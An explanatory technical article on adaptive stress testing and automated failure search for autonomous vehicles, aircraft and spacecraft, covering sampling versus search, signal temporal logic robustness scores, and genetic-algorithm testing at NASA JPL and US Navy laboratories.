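# Adaptive stress testing and automated search for failures in autonomous systems

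## Testing by sampling and testing by search

Automated failure search tests autonomous systems in simulation. Engineers connect a simulator to the system, such as the software that steers a driverless truck or warns two aircraft that they may collide. An optimisation program then varies the simulated conditions until the system fails. The older practice is to draw conditions at random, roughly as often as they occur in the real world, and count the failures. Random drawing works poorly when a system rarely fails, because engineers learn little from the many runs without a failure. Adaptive stress testing, the best-known search method covered here, came out of work on aircraft collision avoidance in the 2010s, and researchers have since applied it to cars, trucks and ships.

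### The parts of a simulated test

Much of the later work takes its vocabulary from *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020). The *system under test* is the autonomous system whose failures the testers want to find. It runs inside a simulated *environment*, which contains everything else, including the air or road, other traffic, and the signals that reach the sensors. A *disturbance* is anything in the environment that the test may vary. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives as examples the strength and direction of the wind and the movements of pedestrians and other vehicles. A *specification* states what must hold during a run, and a *failure* is any violation of it. For two aircraft, the specification may be that they never have a near mid-air collision, which means coming within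 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same moment.

A run consists of time steps, with a new disturbance at each step. Corso and colleagues write **x** for the sequence of disturbances and **s** for the resulting sequence of simulator states, and treat the simulator as a function, **s** = f(**x**). They hold the system and the environment fixed, so only the disturbances can affect what happens.

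If ten disturbances are possible at each of fifty steps, there are 10⁵⁰ different runs, far too many to test. Testers cannot shrink the problem by examining the system alone, because a collision with a pedestrian also depends on what the pedestrian does.

To assess likelihood, testers also need a *disturbance model* p(**x**), which gives the probability of each sequence in the real environment. The accuracy of every probability the test produces depends on this model. Testers can build it from data or expert judgement, but sometimes they use neither. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested commercial self-driving truck software by adding errors to the truck's estimate of where the nearest vehicle was. They assumed that the errors followed a bell-shaped distribution and grew with distance, rather than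 measuring a real sensor, and treated them as the worst that a sensor meeting its requirements would produce.

### Why sampling is slow

Drawing disturbances from p(**x**) and running the simulator on each draw is called Monte Carlo sampling. Suppose a system fails once in a million runs. The chance that a single run passes is 0.999999, and the chance that n independent runs all pass is 0.999999ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, that number has to fall to 0.05:

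n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999999) ≈ 2,996,000

If a system fails about once in a million runs, testers need about three million runs to have a good chance of seeing at least one failure. In general, they need roughly three divided by the failure rate.

Three million runs without a failure show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below one in a million. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same calculation to cars on real roads. Its formula is n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), where n is the number of failure-free miles needed, C is the desired confidence and R is the probability of driving one mile without a failure. American drivers then caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that driverless cars did no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night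 at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the rate to within 20%, rather than only bounding it, would take the same fleet about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years.

The smaller of those distances no longer looks absurd. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had reached 271 million driverless miles by September 2026, as Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reported. The company counts 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. (The RAND formula assumes one unchanging system, though, and a fleet that receives software updates is not that.)

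Two months later, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the country. According to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), repeated incidents in construction zones had led California's regulators to intervene. A system with a good average safety record can still fail repeatedly under one set of conditions, and testers want to find such weaknesses before regulators have to intervene.

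Simulated miles cost less than real ones, but it still takes many of them to show that failures are rare. Warner and colleagues ran the truck software through 2,000 Monte Carlo simulations of another vehicle cutting in ahead of the truck, and none ended in a collision. The runs took a little over 26 hours. By the rule of three, they show only that the failure rate under the assumed sensor errors is probably below one in 667.

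At that speed, three million runs would take one machine four and a half years. Spread over many machines, they would cost roughly $47,000 at the $1.20 per machine-hour that Warner and colleagues paid. A truck maker could afford that once, but testing to a target of one failure in a billion would cost a thousand times as much, and the runs would have to be repeated for each new version of the software.

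Sampling works well when the driving system is poor. When Warner and colleagues replaced the commercial software with the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple equation for how a car behaves in traffic, 40.1% of the Monte Carlo runs ended in a collision. Sampling becomes less effective as the system improves, which is a problem for anyone about to put the system on the road.

### Three tasks

Unlike sampling, search does not require tests to be typical. Its results depend on the tester's task, and Corso and colleagues distinguish three such tasks.

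**Falsification** looks for any sequence of disturbances that breaks the specification, which they write as ψ:

find **x** such that f(**x**) ∉ ψ

The symbol ∉ means that the run is outside the set of runs that satisfy ψ. A sequence that produces such a run is a *counterexample*. Falsification is used to find out whether and how a system can fail, and it needs no disturbance model. An engineer can replay a counterexample, see what went wrong and repair the system.

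The trouble is that the answer to "can it fail?" is often a trivial yes. Lee and colleagues point out that an oncoming car can always swerve into the lane at the last moment, and no driving software could avoid the crash. **Most likely failure analysis** therefore looks for the counterexample with the highest probability under the disturbance model:

maximise p(**x**) over all **x** such that f(**x**) ∉ ψ

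This is the task for which Lee and colleagues designed adaptive stress testing.

**Failure probability estimation** asks how often the system will fail:

P(fail) = E[ 1{ f(**x**) ∉ ψ } ]

The term in braces is 1 when a run fails and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over disturbances drawn from p(**x**). The result is the probability of failure, which a regulator needs when deciding whether to accept a system.

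The probability of a system's most likely failure is easy to confuse with its overall probability of failure. Suppose system A fails on exactly one disturbance sequence, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and system B fails on a thousand different sequences, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000. A's single failure is ten times as likely as any one of B's, but B fails in one run out of 100 and A in one out of 10,000. Finding the most likely failure identifies the scenario that most deserves attention, but does not show how much else is wrong.

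A falsifier's hit rate is even less informative about risk. Warner and colleagues tried two search methods on the truck software that had survived 2,000 random runs, with 300 evaluation runs each. Adaptive stress testing produced collisions in 94.6% of its runs, and diffusion-based failure sampling, which repeatedly retrains a generative model on the most dangerous sensor errors found so far, produced them in 3.1%. The software and the manoeuvre were the same throughout. The 94.6% figure measures how well the search agent had learned to cause collisions, not how often the truck would crash when another vehicle cuts in. It also doesn't show that the truck has hundreds of flaws, because Warner and colleagues found that adaptive stress testing tended to settle on a single pattern of failure and repeat it. The collisions found by the diffusion method were more varied and much more probable under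 the noise model.

There is a legitimate route from biased tests back to a failure rate, called *importance sampling*. The tester draws disturbances from an altered distribution q(**x**), under which failures are common, and then corrects for the alteration by giving each failure the weight p(**x**)/q(**x**):

estimated P(fail) = (1/N) · Σ [ p(**x**ᵢ) / q(**x**ᵢ) ] · 1{ f(**x**ᵢ) ∉ ψ }

If the sampling distribution q makes a certain gust a thousand times more likely than it really is, a failure under that gust counts as a thousandth of a failure. This correction requires q to give a nonzero probability to every disturbance that could cause a failure. If q gives a disturbance zero probability, the estimate leaves out the failures it causes, with no sign that they are missing.

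In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) used importance sampling on a neural network that detects runways, to supplement the certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft by the US Federal Aviation Administration. They note that estimating the failure rate, the third task, also accomplishes the other two, because it requires collecting failures along with their likelihoods. Few falsifiers estimate the rate. Their searches usually cover a limited part of the failure space, according to *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026).

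### Proof, black boxes and learning

None of these tasks can show that a system is safe. A search may find no failures because there are none or because it looked in the wrong places. Engineers who need a guarantee use *formal verification*, which proves a property for every possible run of a mathematical model. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish verification, which proves the specification for all inputs, from testing, which checks it only for selected ones.

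Model checking, one branch of verification, exhaustively explores the states of a model. Automated theorem proving, another branch, searches for a logical proof, and if it finds none, the question generally remains undecided. Both have trouble with large systems. The usual workaround, which Lee and colleagues describe, is to simplify the model or verify only part of the system. The guarantee then covers the simplified version, and the proof does not show whether it also holds for the actual aircraft.

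Verification is a *white-box* method, meaning that it uses knowledge of the system's internals, while *black-box testing* uses only inputs and outputs. Testers need black-box methods when the manufacturer keeps the code secret. For example, the ship models in Sitorus and colleagues' work can arrive as compiled files that hide the algorithm and protect the supplier's intellectual property. Corso and colleagues observe that engineers can prove some properties of a small neural network by analysing its weights, but a network with millions or billions of parameters is generally too large for this and has to be tested as a black box, even when its internals are available. Black-box testing builds confidence only gradually. A Stanford AI Lab blog post on these methods lists as an open problem how sure a tester can be that a system is safe when the search has found no failure.

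Many search agents rely on *reinforcement learning*, which trains a program by trial and error. At each step the program observes a state, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts it adjusts its *policy*, the rule for choosing an action in each state, to raise the total reward. The standard mathematical model of this process is the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action.

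When failure search uses reinforcement learning, the learner is the tester's algorithm rather than the autonomous system. Its actions are the disturbances, and the system under test is part of the environment it acts on. The algorithm is rewarded for causing a failure and, in adaptive stress testing, for doing so with likely disturbances. Because it aims to maximize total reward over the run, an early gust that does no immediate harm can get credit for a collision half a minute later.

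An algorithm that learns a policy also doesn't have to choose the whole sequence of disturbances in advance, which helps with long runs. But Corso and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning can need many simulations and that its training procedures are sometimes brittle.

### Search agents and opponents

Corso and colleagues, like much of the technical literature, call the algorithm that picks the disturbances an "adversary". The word also means an enemy, which causes confusion when the system being tested is military. Here, a *search agent* is the tester's algorithm, which can control the wind, the sensor errors and every other vehicle at once, and can restart the simulation as often as the budget allows. An *opponent* is a real or simulated enemy that has its own aims and tries to defeat the system with whatever forces it has.

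The disturbance model assumes that no opponent is choosing the disturbances. It makes sense to call a gust improbable, because the wind does not depend on the autopilot's weaknesses. But an enemy who finds a manoeuvre that defeats a drone will use it every time, however rare it was before. The question for any of these methods is therefore how well a tester's search can substitute for an enemy's.

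## Measuring how close a run came to failure

When a simulator reports only pass or fail, its output doesn't show which passing runs came closer to failure. Until the search agent finds a first failure, it has no basis for choosing one disturbance over another and does no better than random sampling.

In adaptive stress testing, a yes-or-no signal can even steer the agent away from failures. The agent receives a large penalty if a run ends without a failure and a small one for each unlikely disturbance along the way. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* that a mature system fails only after a series of unlikely disturbances, so the small penalties discourage the agent from choosing the disturbances that would cause a failure. It may learn to choose only likely disturbances and never cause a failure.

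### Miss distance

The usual remedy is a graded score. For collisions, the obvious choice is the *miss distance*, the shortest distance between the two vehicles or people during the run. If a car passes one metre from a pedestrian in one run and ten metres away in another, the first run is the better starting point for further changes.

Koren and Kochenderfer tested a simulated car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk. In the easy version, the search agent's final penalty grew with how far the car was from the pedestrian at the end of the run. In two harder versions they removed this distance term, and two earlier search methods found no collisions. Go-Explore, an algorithm that saves promising points from past runs and restarts from them, found some. A search can therefore find failures without a graded score if it explores well enough. But the experiment doesn't isolate how much the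 distance term helps, because in the easy version even average disturbances led to a collision.

*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) defines miss distance as closeness to whatever event the testers are looking for, so it need not be a physical distance. In that paper, the event is a fault in software that predicts an aircraft's path.

A single distance can also rank runs wrongly. If one aircraft passes 150 feet directly above another, the encounter is not a near mid-air collision, because the vertical separation exceeds 100 feet. Two aircraft 450 feet apart horizontally and 80 feet apart vertically do have a near mid-air collision, although they are 457 feet apart in a straight line. A search agent that minimised straight-line distance would rank the first encounter as closer to failure, so testers need a score that follows from the specification.

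### Signal temporal logic

*Signal temporal logic* (STL) is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, such as speed or altitude. The review *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) credits the language to Maler and Nickovic (2004) and its standard score, called *robustness*, to Donzé and Maler (2010).

An STL formula starts from simple comparisons, such as "speed is at most 120". It joins them with "not", "and" and "or", and adds three operators for time:

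- *always* φ: φ holds at every moment;
- *eventually* φ: φ holds at some moment;
- φ₁ *until* φ₂: φ₁ holds at least until φ₂ becomes true.

Each operator can carry a time window, such as the first 20 seconds. A positive robustness value means that the run satisfies the formula, and a negative value means that it violates it. The score of a long formula comes from the scores of its parts:

| Formula | Robustness |
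|---|---|
| x ≥ c | x − c |
| not φ | the score of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ₁ and φ₂ | the smaller of the two scores |
| φ₁ or φ₂ | the larger of the two scores |
| always φ | the smallest score of φ at any moment in the window |
| eventually φ | the largest score of φ at any moment in the window |

"And" takes the smaller of its two parts' scores because both parts must hold. "Always" is an "and" over every moment, and "eventually" is an "or" over the same moments.

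"Until" combines the two. Each moment t′ at which φ₂ might become true gets a score equal to the smaller of φ₂'s score at t′ and φ₁'s lowest score up to t′. The robustness is the largest of these scores. Suppose a drone must stay above 50 metres until it is within 100 metres of its landing pad. Its altitude is 80, then 60, then 70 metres, while its distance from the pad is 400, then 200, then 60 metres. At the third moment, the drone is inside the 100-metre limit by 40 metres, and its lowest altitude so far is 10 metres above the 50-metre limit, so that moment scores 10. The first two moments have negative scores because the drone is still too far from the pad, so the run scores 10.

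*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives a simpler example, a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. In one run, the car used full throttle early and none later. Its speed peaked at 119.6 within those 20 seconds, so the robustness was about +0.4. Full throttle throughout raised the peak to 120.2 and lowered the robustness to about −0.2, which made that run a counterexample.

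In the first of those runs, the car passed 120 shortly after the window closed. Standard robustness doesn't reflect this because it measures margins in speed, not time. Temporal robustness, a separate measure, is how far events could shift earlier or later before the verdict changed.

### A near mid-air collision in numbers

Corso and colleagues write the requirement that two aircraft never have a near mid-air collision as an STL formula, with d_h for horizontal and d_v for vertical separation in feet:

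always not (d_h < 500 and d_v < 100)

The part in brackets has the score min(500 − d_h, 100 − d_v). "Not" reverses the sign, which turns the minimum into a maximum, and "always" takes the lowest value over the run:

ρ = min over time of max(d_h − 500, d_v − 100)

Here is an encounter sampled at three moments, with a fourth that would change the result:

| Horizontal (ft) | Vertical (ft) | d_h − 500 | d_v − 100 | Larger of the two |
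|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 50 | 2,500 | −50 | 2,500 |
| 800 | 120 | 300 | 20 | 300 |
| 450 | 130 | −50 | 30 | 30 |
| 450 | 80 | −50 | −20 | −20 |

The first three moments give 2,500, 300 and 30, so the run scores 30. If the run also includes the fourth moment, it scores −20 and violates the specification.

A score of 30 means that every separation in the run could have been almost 30 feet smaller without causing a near mid-air collision. *Falsification of Multiple Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) states more generally that small changes in the signals cannot alter the verdict when the score is far from zero. A score of exactly zero is inconclusive, and conventions for handling it differ.

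Falsification becomes a minimisation problem. The search agent changes the disturbances, runs the simulator, computes ρ and repeats until ρ falls below zero. How well this works depends on how ρ varies as the disturbances change.

### The choice of units

In the table's second row, the aircraft are 800 feet apart horizontally and 120 feet apart vertically, which gives margins of 300 and 20 feet. The score is 300 because "or" takes the larger margin. A disturbance that brought the aircraft 15 feet closer vertically would leave the score unchanged. Reducing the vertical separation has no effect until the horizontal separation falls below 520 feet.

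Testers call this the *scale problem*. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) illustrates it with a car whose speed must exceed 20 whenever its engine turns faster than 4,000 revolutions per minute. Engine margins run into the thousands and speed margins into the tens, so the engine margin masks the speed margin. Measuring the engine in revolutions per hour would make the masking worse, even though the car would behave the same.

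When a specification joins two requirements with "and", its score is the smaller of their two scores, so the score tends to reflect only the quantity with the smaller figures. Zhang and colleagues required a simulated car to keep both its speed and its engine revolutions below set limits, and gave Breach, a standard falsification tool, 30 attempts at each setting. For one speed limit, Breach found a violation in 15 of the 30 attempts. It found one every time when they made the speed figures a hundred times smaller, and never when they made them ten times larger. With the larger speed figures, the score depended on the engine revolutions, so Breach used its attempts trying to break the engine limit, which was impossible in this model.

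Units also distort comparisons between failures. *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization* (Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) treats a lower score as a more dangerous failure. In one example, a quadcopter must fly below 3 metres whenever its battery is below 30%. Its score is max(b − 0.3, 3 − h), where b is the battery level as a fraction and h is the altitude in metres. A quadcopter at 20 metres with 29% battery scores −0.01. Another at 3.2 metres with 10% battery scores −0.2, so the formula ranks it as the worse failure, though an engineer might disagree.

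The natural fix is to *normalise* the quantities by rescaling them all to a similar range. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) uses a score between 0 and 1, with 0 for any violation. Corso and colleagues note that normalising requires the range of each variable, which testers may not know in advance. Normalising can also make the search less successful. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the speed by ten, they brought it closer to the scale of the engine figures, as normalising would, and Breach's average over five versions of the specification fell from 11.2 successes in 30 to 0.4.

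Zhang and colleagues' own repair never compares the two margins. They treat the choice between sub-formulas as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler who must find out which of several slot machines pays best while still playing them. In each round the algorithm picks one sub-formula and tries to lower its score alone. Its reward is

(highest score so far − latest score) / highest score so far

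which is the proportion by which the search has reduced that sub-formula's score. Units cancel out of a proportion. The algorithm mostly picks the sub-formula that is yielding more, but sometimes returns to the other in case it has improved. On the five rescaled versions where Breach averaged 0.4 successes, one form of this method averaged 27.6.

The method handles only two sub-formulas. When "or" joins them, both must fail at the same moment, so the algorithm scores one only at moments when the other is violated. This works if each is easy to violate separately. A later tool, ForeSee, handles longer specifications by searching over the formula's structure. It scores a chosen sequence of sub-formulas numerically and checks only whether the others are true or false.

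### Kinks and smooth approximations

*Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) proves that the robustness score is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the signals. But the score has kinks where a minimum or maximum switches from one quantity to another, and many optimisation methods assume a smooth curve.

Ghosh and colleagues compared searches that model a combined score with searches that model its parts separately. Both used Gaussian processes, statistical models that predict the score of untried conditions from those already tried. On a test function defined as the larger of two smooth curves, the search with a single model of the combined score took more than 35 steps to settle on the lowest point, and in 5 of 15 trials it never did. Modelling each curve separately and then taking the maximum reduced this to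 about 5 steps in all 15 trials. In one test of a learned controller driving a toy car up a hill, the search with a single model found fewer counterexamples than random sampling. Separate models require the score of each sub-formula, which testers normally have because they wrote the specification.

Another repair replaces the maximum with a smooth formula:

smooth max(v₁, …, vₙ) = (1/β) · ln(e^(βv₁) + … + e^(βvₙ))

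*ScanSTL* (2026) states that the log-sum-exp approximation is never lower than the true maximum of n values and exceeds it by at most ln(n)/β. A larger β makes the approximation more accurate but sharpens the bend where one value overtakes another as the largest. *STLCG++* (2025) describes the common compromise of starting with a small β and raising it during optimisation.

The smooth maximum's error matters when the score is near zero, because it can change the sign. For example, if two aircraft are 495 feet apart horizontally and 95 feet apart vertically, both margins are −5, so this is a near mid-air collision with a score of −5. With β = 0.1, the smooth maximum is −5 + ln(2)/0.1 ≈ +1.9, and the violation is misclassified as safe.

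*Sound Compilation of Weighted Event Signal Temporal Logic to Timeless Geometric Control* (2026) restores the guarantee by subtracting ln(2)/β, after which a positive score again implies that the specification holds. This correction can cause false alarms. For example, aircraft at 450 and 105 feet are safe with a margin of 5, but the corrected formula gives about −1.9. For a tester, false alarms are better than missed failures, because the exact score of a suspicious run is very easy to compute, while nobody re-examines a run that looked safe. The errors also grow with the length of the run. With the same β, a smooth minimum over 1,000 time steps can be off by as much as 69 feet.

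Smoothing helps most when the optimiser can use derivatives, which a black-box simulator does not supply. The simulator itself may also not be smooth, even if the score is.

### Flat regions

The hardest defect to fix is a score that doesn't change at all. A car's gear takes only whole-number values, so a specification about gears can give the same robustness over a large range of throttle and brake inputs. In *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals*, Ernst and Fejlek (2024) ran a widely used optimiser on such a specification. It almost always stopped immediately because neighbouring runs had the same score. Rescaling or smoothing the formula doesn't fix this, because the score doesn't contain the information the optimiser needs.

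One solution is to ignore the score for a while. Ernst and Fejlek's algorithm looks for runs whose outputs differ from those already seen, and uses any that are not failures as starting points for an optimiser. Another solution is to use knowledge of the system to guide the search. *Search-based Software Testing Driven by Domain Knowledge* (Formica, Lawford and Menghi, 2025) describes ATHENA, a tool that combines the automatic score with one that engineers write by hand. For example, an engineer looking for runs in which a car breaks a speed limit might reward high throttle.

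Language models can supply some of that knowledge. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues asked a small model, gpt-5-nano, to break the 120 speed limit. It needed 25.2 simulations on average and failed in one of ten attempts when it was given only numbered inputs and past scores. When the prompt included the rule and identified the throttle, brake and speed by name, the model succeeded in every attempt and needed 1.4 simulations on average.

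Names did not solve the gear problem. Across the standard competition benchmarks for falsification tools, a stronger model, gpt-5-mini, matched or beat the best existing tool on 14 of 21 specifications. But on two of the four specifications about gears, it found no counterexample in ten attempts of up to 100 simulations each. The researchers attribute this to plateaus in the score. FReaK, a tool that does not have to search along the plateau, learns a simplified mathematical model of the system and looks for the least robust run in that model. It found counterexamples to both specifications in every attempt, using an average of 8.7 simulations for one and 2.4 for the other.

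### Safety and liveness

Every score so far is for a run of limited length, which limits the kinds of requirements testing can refute. A *safety property* requires that some bad event never happens, while a *liveness property* requires that some good event eventually happens. Corso and colleagues take this distinction from Alpern and Schneider (1987) and limit their survey to safety properties because a concrete counterexample can show that a system violates one.

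If two aircraft have a near mid-air collision 40 seconds into a run, the first 40 seconds are a complete counterexample, because nothing that happens afterwards can undo it. But suppose a delivery drone must eventually come within 10 feet of its goal, with no time limit, and the simulation ends after an hour with the drone still circling 14 feet away. The formula for "eventually" gives −4, but however long the run, the drone might have arrived after it ended.

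Refuting a liveness property requires an argument that the required event will never happen, however long the run continues. For example, if the simulator is deterministic, and the drone and its surroundings return exactly to an earlier state under disturbances that also repeat, the drone will circle forever. A black-box tester often cannot see the full state, so it cannot make this argument.

In practice, testers add a deadline. Corso and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that must come within 10 feet of its goal in the next 100 seconds. This requirement still uses "eventually", but it is a safety property, because the bad event is reaching the hundredth second without having come that close. The deadline becomes part of the definition of failure. If engineers set it too short, the search will report slow but acceptable runs as counterexamples, and if they set it too long, each test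 takes more simulation time. Defining failure is even harder for a weapon, because holding fire indefinitely may be the right behaviour.

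## Genetic algorithms that search for weaknesses in military controllers

The search agent can use a *genetic algorithm* to choose the next run based on the scores of earlier ones. The algorithm keeps a set of candidate tests, called the population, and makes new tests by combining and altering those that came closest to making the system fail. It uses only the scores, so it suits black-box simulators. US Navy researchers were testing vehicle controllers this way by 1992, about two decades before adaptive stress testing.

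### From one generation to the next

Barltrop, Clement and colleagues describe Nemesis, a framework from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), in *Automated Test Case Selection for Flight Systems using Genetic Algorithms*. They used it to test the fault protection system of Dawn, a spacecraft launched in 2007 to visit the asteroids Vesta and Ceres. Fault protection detects faults on board and responds without waiting for instructions from Earth.

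The engineers wrote each test as a list of four whole numbers, called genes. The first selects the phase of the mission, the second the part of the spacecraft that fails, the third the type of fault, and the fourth a further detail of that fault. What each number means depends on the ones before it, because some faults make no sense in some phases. For example, if a science instrument is switched off during launch, making it fail then is not a useful test. Counting starts at zero, so in a simplified version of the scheme the list (1, 1, 0, 0) means the second phase, the second part that can fail in that phase, the first type of fault available for that part, and the first detail available for that fault.

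A test's *fitness* is its score, and a higher score means the spacecraft did worse. Ideally, the score would be the number of flaws the test exposed, but nobody can count those automatically. The JPL engineers instead combined warning signs, such as whether the spacecraft detected the fault and whether it overran its resources, in a sum with hand-chosen weights.

The first generation of tests is usually random. The algorithm runs every test, picks parents, favoring those with high fitness, makes new tests from them, and repeats until time runs out.

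Early genetic algorithms picked each parent with a probability equal to its share of the population's total fitness. Suppose one test in a population of 15 has a fitness of 100 and the other 14 each have a fitness of 1. That test would supply about 88% of the parents, and its near copies would soon fill the population. If all the fitness scores were between 100 and 101, every test would have almost the same chance of being picked.

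Barltrop and colleagues used *tournament selection* instead, which draws a few tests at random and takes the best as a parent. With 15 tests and tournaments of five, the best test wins a third of the tournaments and the worst four never win. Only the order of the scores matters, so multiplying them all by ten doesn't affect selection. But this doesn't solve the scale problem, because changing units inside a formula can alter the order.

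*Crossover* cuts two parents at the same point and swaps the ends. If the parents are (0, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 0) and the cut comes after the first gene, the children are (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0). The first child is a valid test that moves a fault from the first mission phase to the second. The other is invalid because only one part can fail in the first phase and the list specifies a second. The algorithm redraws the invalid genes at random.

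*Mutation* changes a single gene to another permitted value. Changing the first gene can make all the others meaningless, while changing the last alters a detail of the fault, so Nemesis mutated later genes more often. Mutation mostly tries tests similar to one damaging test, while crossover makes larger changes by combining features of two.

A genetic algorithm tends to fill its population with copies of one good solution. This is a problem for a tester who wants to find every flaw. Nemesis therefore used *fitness sharing*, which lowers a test's fitness according to how many similar tests the population contains.

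### Two opposite searches at the Naval Research Laboratory

The US Naval Research Laboratory in Washington used genetic algorithms to build controllers before it used them to test controllers. *Using a Genetic Algorithm to Learn Behaviors for Autonomous Vehicles* (Schultz and Grefenstette, 1992) described SAMUEL, a program that evolved sets of if-then rules in simulation for tasks such as dogfighting and missile evasion. In one task, an underwater vehicle with a simple sonar had to cross a minefield to reach a fixed object. A vehicle that came within 50 units of the object scored 1. A vehicle that hit a mine or ran out of fuel scored 50/(50 + r), where r was its remaining distance to the object. A vehicle lost 450 units from the object therefore scored 0.1, and one lost 100 units away scored 0.33, so the algorithm could distinguish a narrow failure from a bad one.

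To test a controller, Schultz, Grefenstette and Kenneth De Jong held it fixed and evolved the faults instead. They presented the idea in June 1992 in *Adaptive Testing of Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, which looked for weaknesses in the controllers of autonomous aircraft. Their *Test and evaluation by genetic algorithms* (1993) described how a genetic algorithm chose sets of faults for a vehicle simulator and searched for combinations that made the controller do something noteworthy.

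They ran two opposite searches. One looked for the smallest set of faults that degrades the vehicle's performance, and the other for the largest set that the vehicle can tolerate without a significant loss. If F is a set of faults, |F| the number of faults in it, L(F) the resulting loss of performance and ε the largest acceptable loss, the two problems are:

minimise |F| subject to L(F) > ε

maximise |F| subject to L(F) ≤ ε

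A small damaging set of faults shows engineers a weakness worth repairing, and a large harmless set shows where the controller copes well, but neither result is a proof. A search that finds three faults that together bring down an aircraft may have missed a damaging pair. And a controller that tolerates ten particular faults may not tolerate nine of them, because two faults can cancel each other out. For example, two altimeters with opposite errors may average to the right altitude until one is repaired.

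Testers also had to decide what counts as degraded. One option is to measure how far the controller's response was from an ideal one, but then someone has to work out the ideal response to each scenario. Hickey, Vlahopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of Unsupervised Testing for Software Systems of Autonomous Vehicles*, prefer another definition from the 1993 work, under which a scenario is "interesting" if minimal fault activity causes the mission to fail or the vehicle to be lost.

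### An interceptor's flight path

The Navy's air warfare centre at Patuxent River, Maryland, soon applied the method to an enemy's movements. Davies, McMaster and Stark (1994), in *The Use of Genetic Algorithms for Flight Test and Evaluation*, wanted a way to test the Pilot's Associate, a group of expert systems that would advise a fighter pilot in combat. They wrote that nobody had used genetic algorithms for testing before, although their reference list includes the Naval Research Laboratory's 1992 paper.

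The researchers first tested the algorithm on an abstract geometry problem, and it found the best solution after examining less than 2% of the possibilities. They then used it to design the flight path of a hostile interceptor approaching a friendly escort fighter, with a formula representing the escort's weaknesses.

The first scoring formula measured only distance. Scores improved rapidly, but some of the winning paths put the interceptor below zero altitude. The researchers then added limits on quantities such as speed, taken from *Jane's*, the reference work on military aircraft, and rewarded paths that ended with the two aircraft on similar headings. The new paths were more interesting, but the researchers still considered them simplistic.

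A later formula also rewarded the interceptor, once it was less than two miles from the target, for being inside the target's 60-degree "lethal cone", a region from which an attacker is well placed to shoot. The algorithm did not find the cone in the time allowed. Its population settled in *local minima*, paths that scored better than any similar path but worse than the best paths elsewhere.

Davies and colleagues blamed their encoding for the algorithm's failure to find the cone. Each path was a list of thrust, roll, pitch and yaw settings at successive moments, which could send an aircraft anywhere. The algorithm spent its time finding paths that approached the target at all, while the researchers wanted to know the best way to approach it. They expected that a longer run would have found the cone, but their Macintosh II was too slow for one.

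The rule for discarding old paths also affected the search. When each new pair of paths replaced the two worst in the population, scores improved quickly, but the search became limited to refining the paths it already had. When the new pair replaced two paths at random, good paths were sometimes lost and scores stayed poor for longer. In one of these runs, the paths changed drastically near the end and the score improved. For tests that can run unattended, the researchers recommended a large population, with either random replacement or a completely new population each generation.

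They also listed three shapes a weakness can take. Performance may decline smoothly, as when a missile's chance of a kill changes gradually with the attacker's position in the cone. It may drop suddenly, as when an aircraft flies at a "blind speed" that a pulse-Doppler radar cannot detect. Or it may dip slightly in one small region. Their experiments covered only the smooth case, which should have been the easiest. A blind speed would be harder to find because the scores at other speeds don't guide the search towards it.

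Their advice was mainly about how to set up the search. Penalising paths that go underground wastes time, because the algorithm still has to create and score them. It is better to reject them as soon as they arise, before they enter the population. Testers should also fix the parts of a test that would never vary in practice, and encode tests in larger units, which for an aircraft could mean whole manoeuvres rather than control settings. The tool should save snapshots of the population, because a small weakness found early may matter to the tester even if the search moves on to a bigger one.

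Testers can easily exclude unrealisable tests such as those that put an aircraft below the ground. But if they exclude every test in which a hostile aircraft exceeds the top speed listed in a reference book, they may rule out something the enemy can actually do.

### Dawn and the fault in the scripts

The Dawn team had a rare chance to check a genetic algorithm against known answers, because the mission's engineers had already reduced the possible tests to a manageable number and run all of them in roughly random order. Barltrop and colleagues ran their algorithm 1,000 times on the stored results. After the first generation of 15 random tests, it found the four worst cases sooner than random selection did.

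Betts and Petty (2016), in *Automated Search-Based Robustness Testing for Autonomous Vehicle Software*, made a similar comparison with a simulated drone that had to fly through an entryway. As the reference, they ran every combination of starting conditions and faults in the test set. A genetic algorithm and a search guided by a fast approximation of the simulator both did better than Monte Carlo sampling at finding the single hardest test and the fifty hardest. This is good evidence that search beats sampling, but testers can check results this way only when the test set is small enough to run in full, in which case they hardly need a search.

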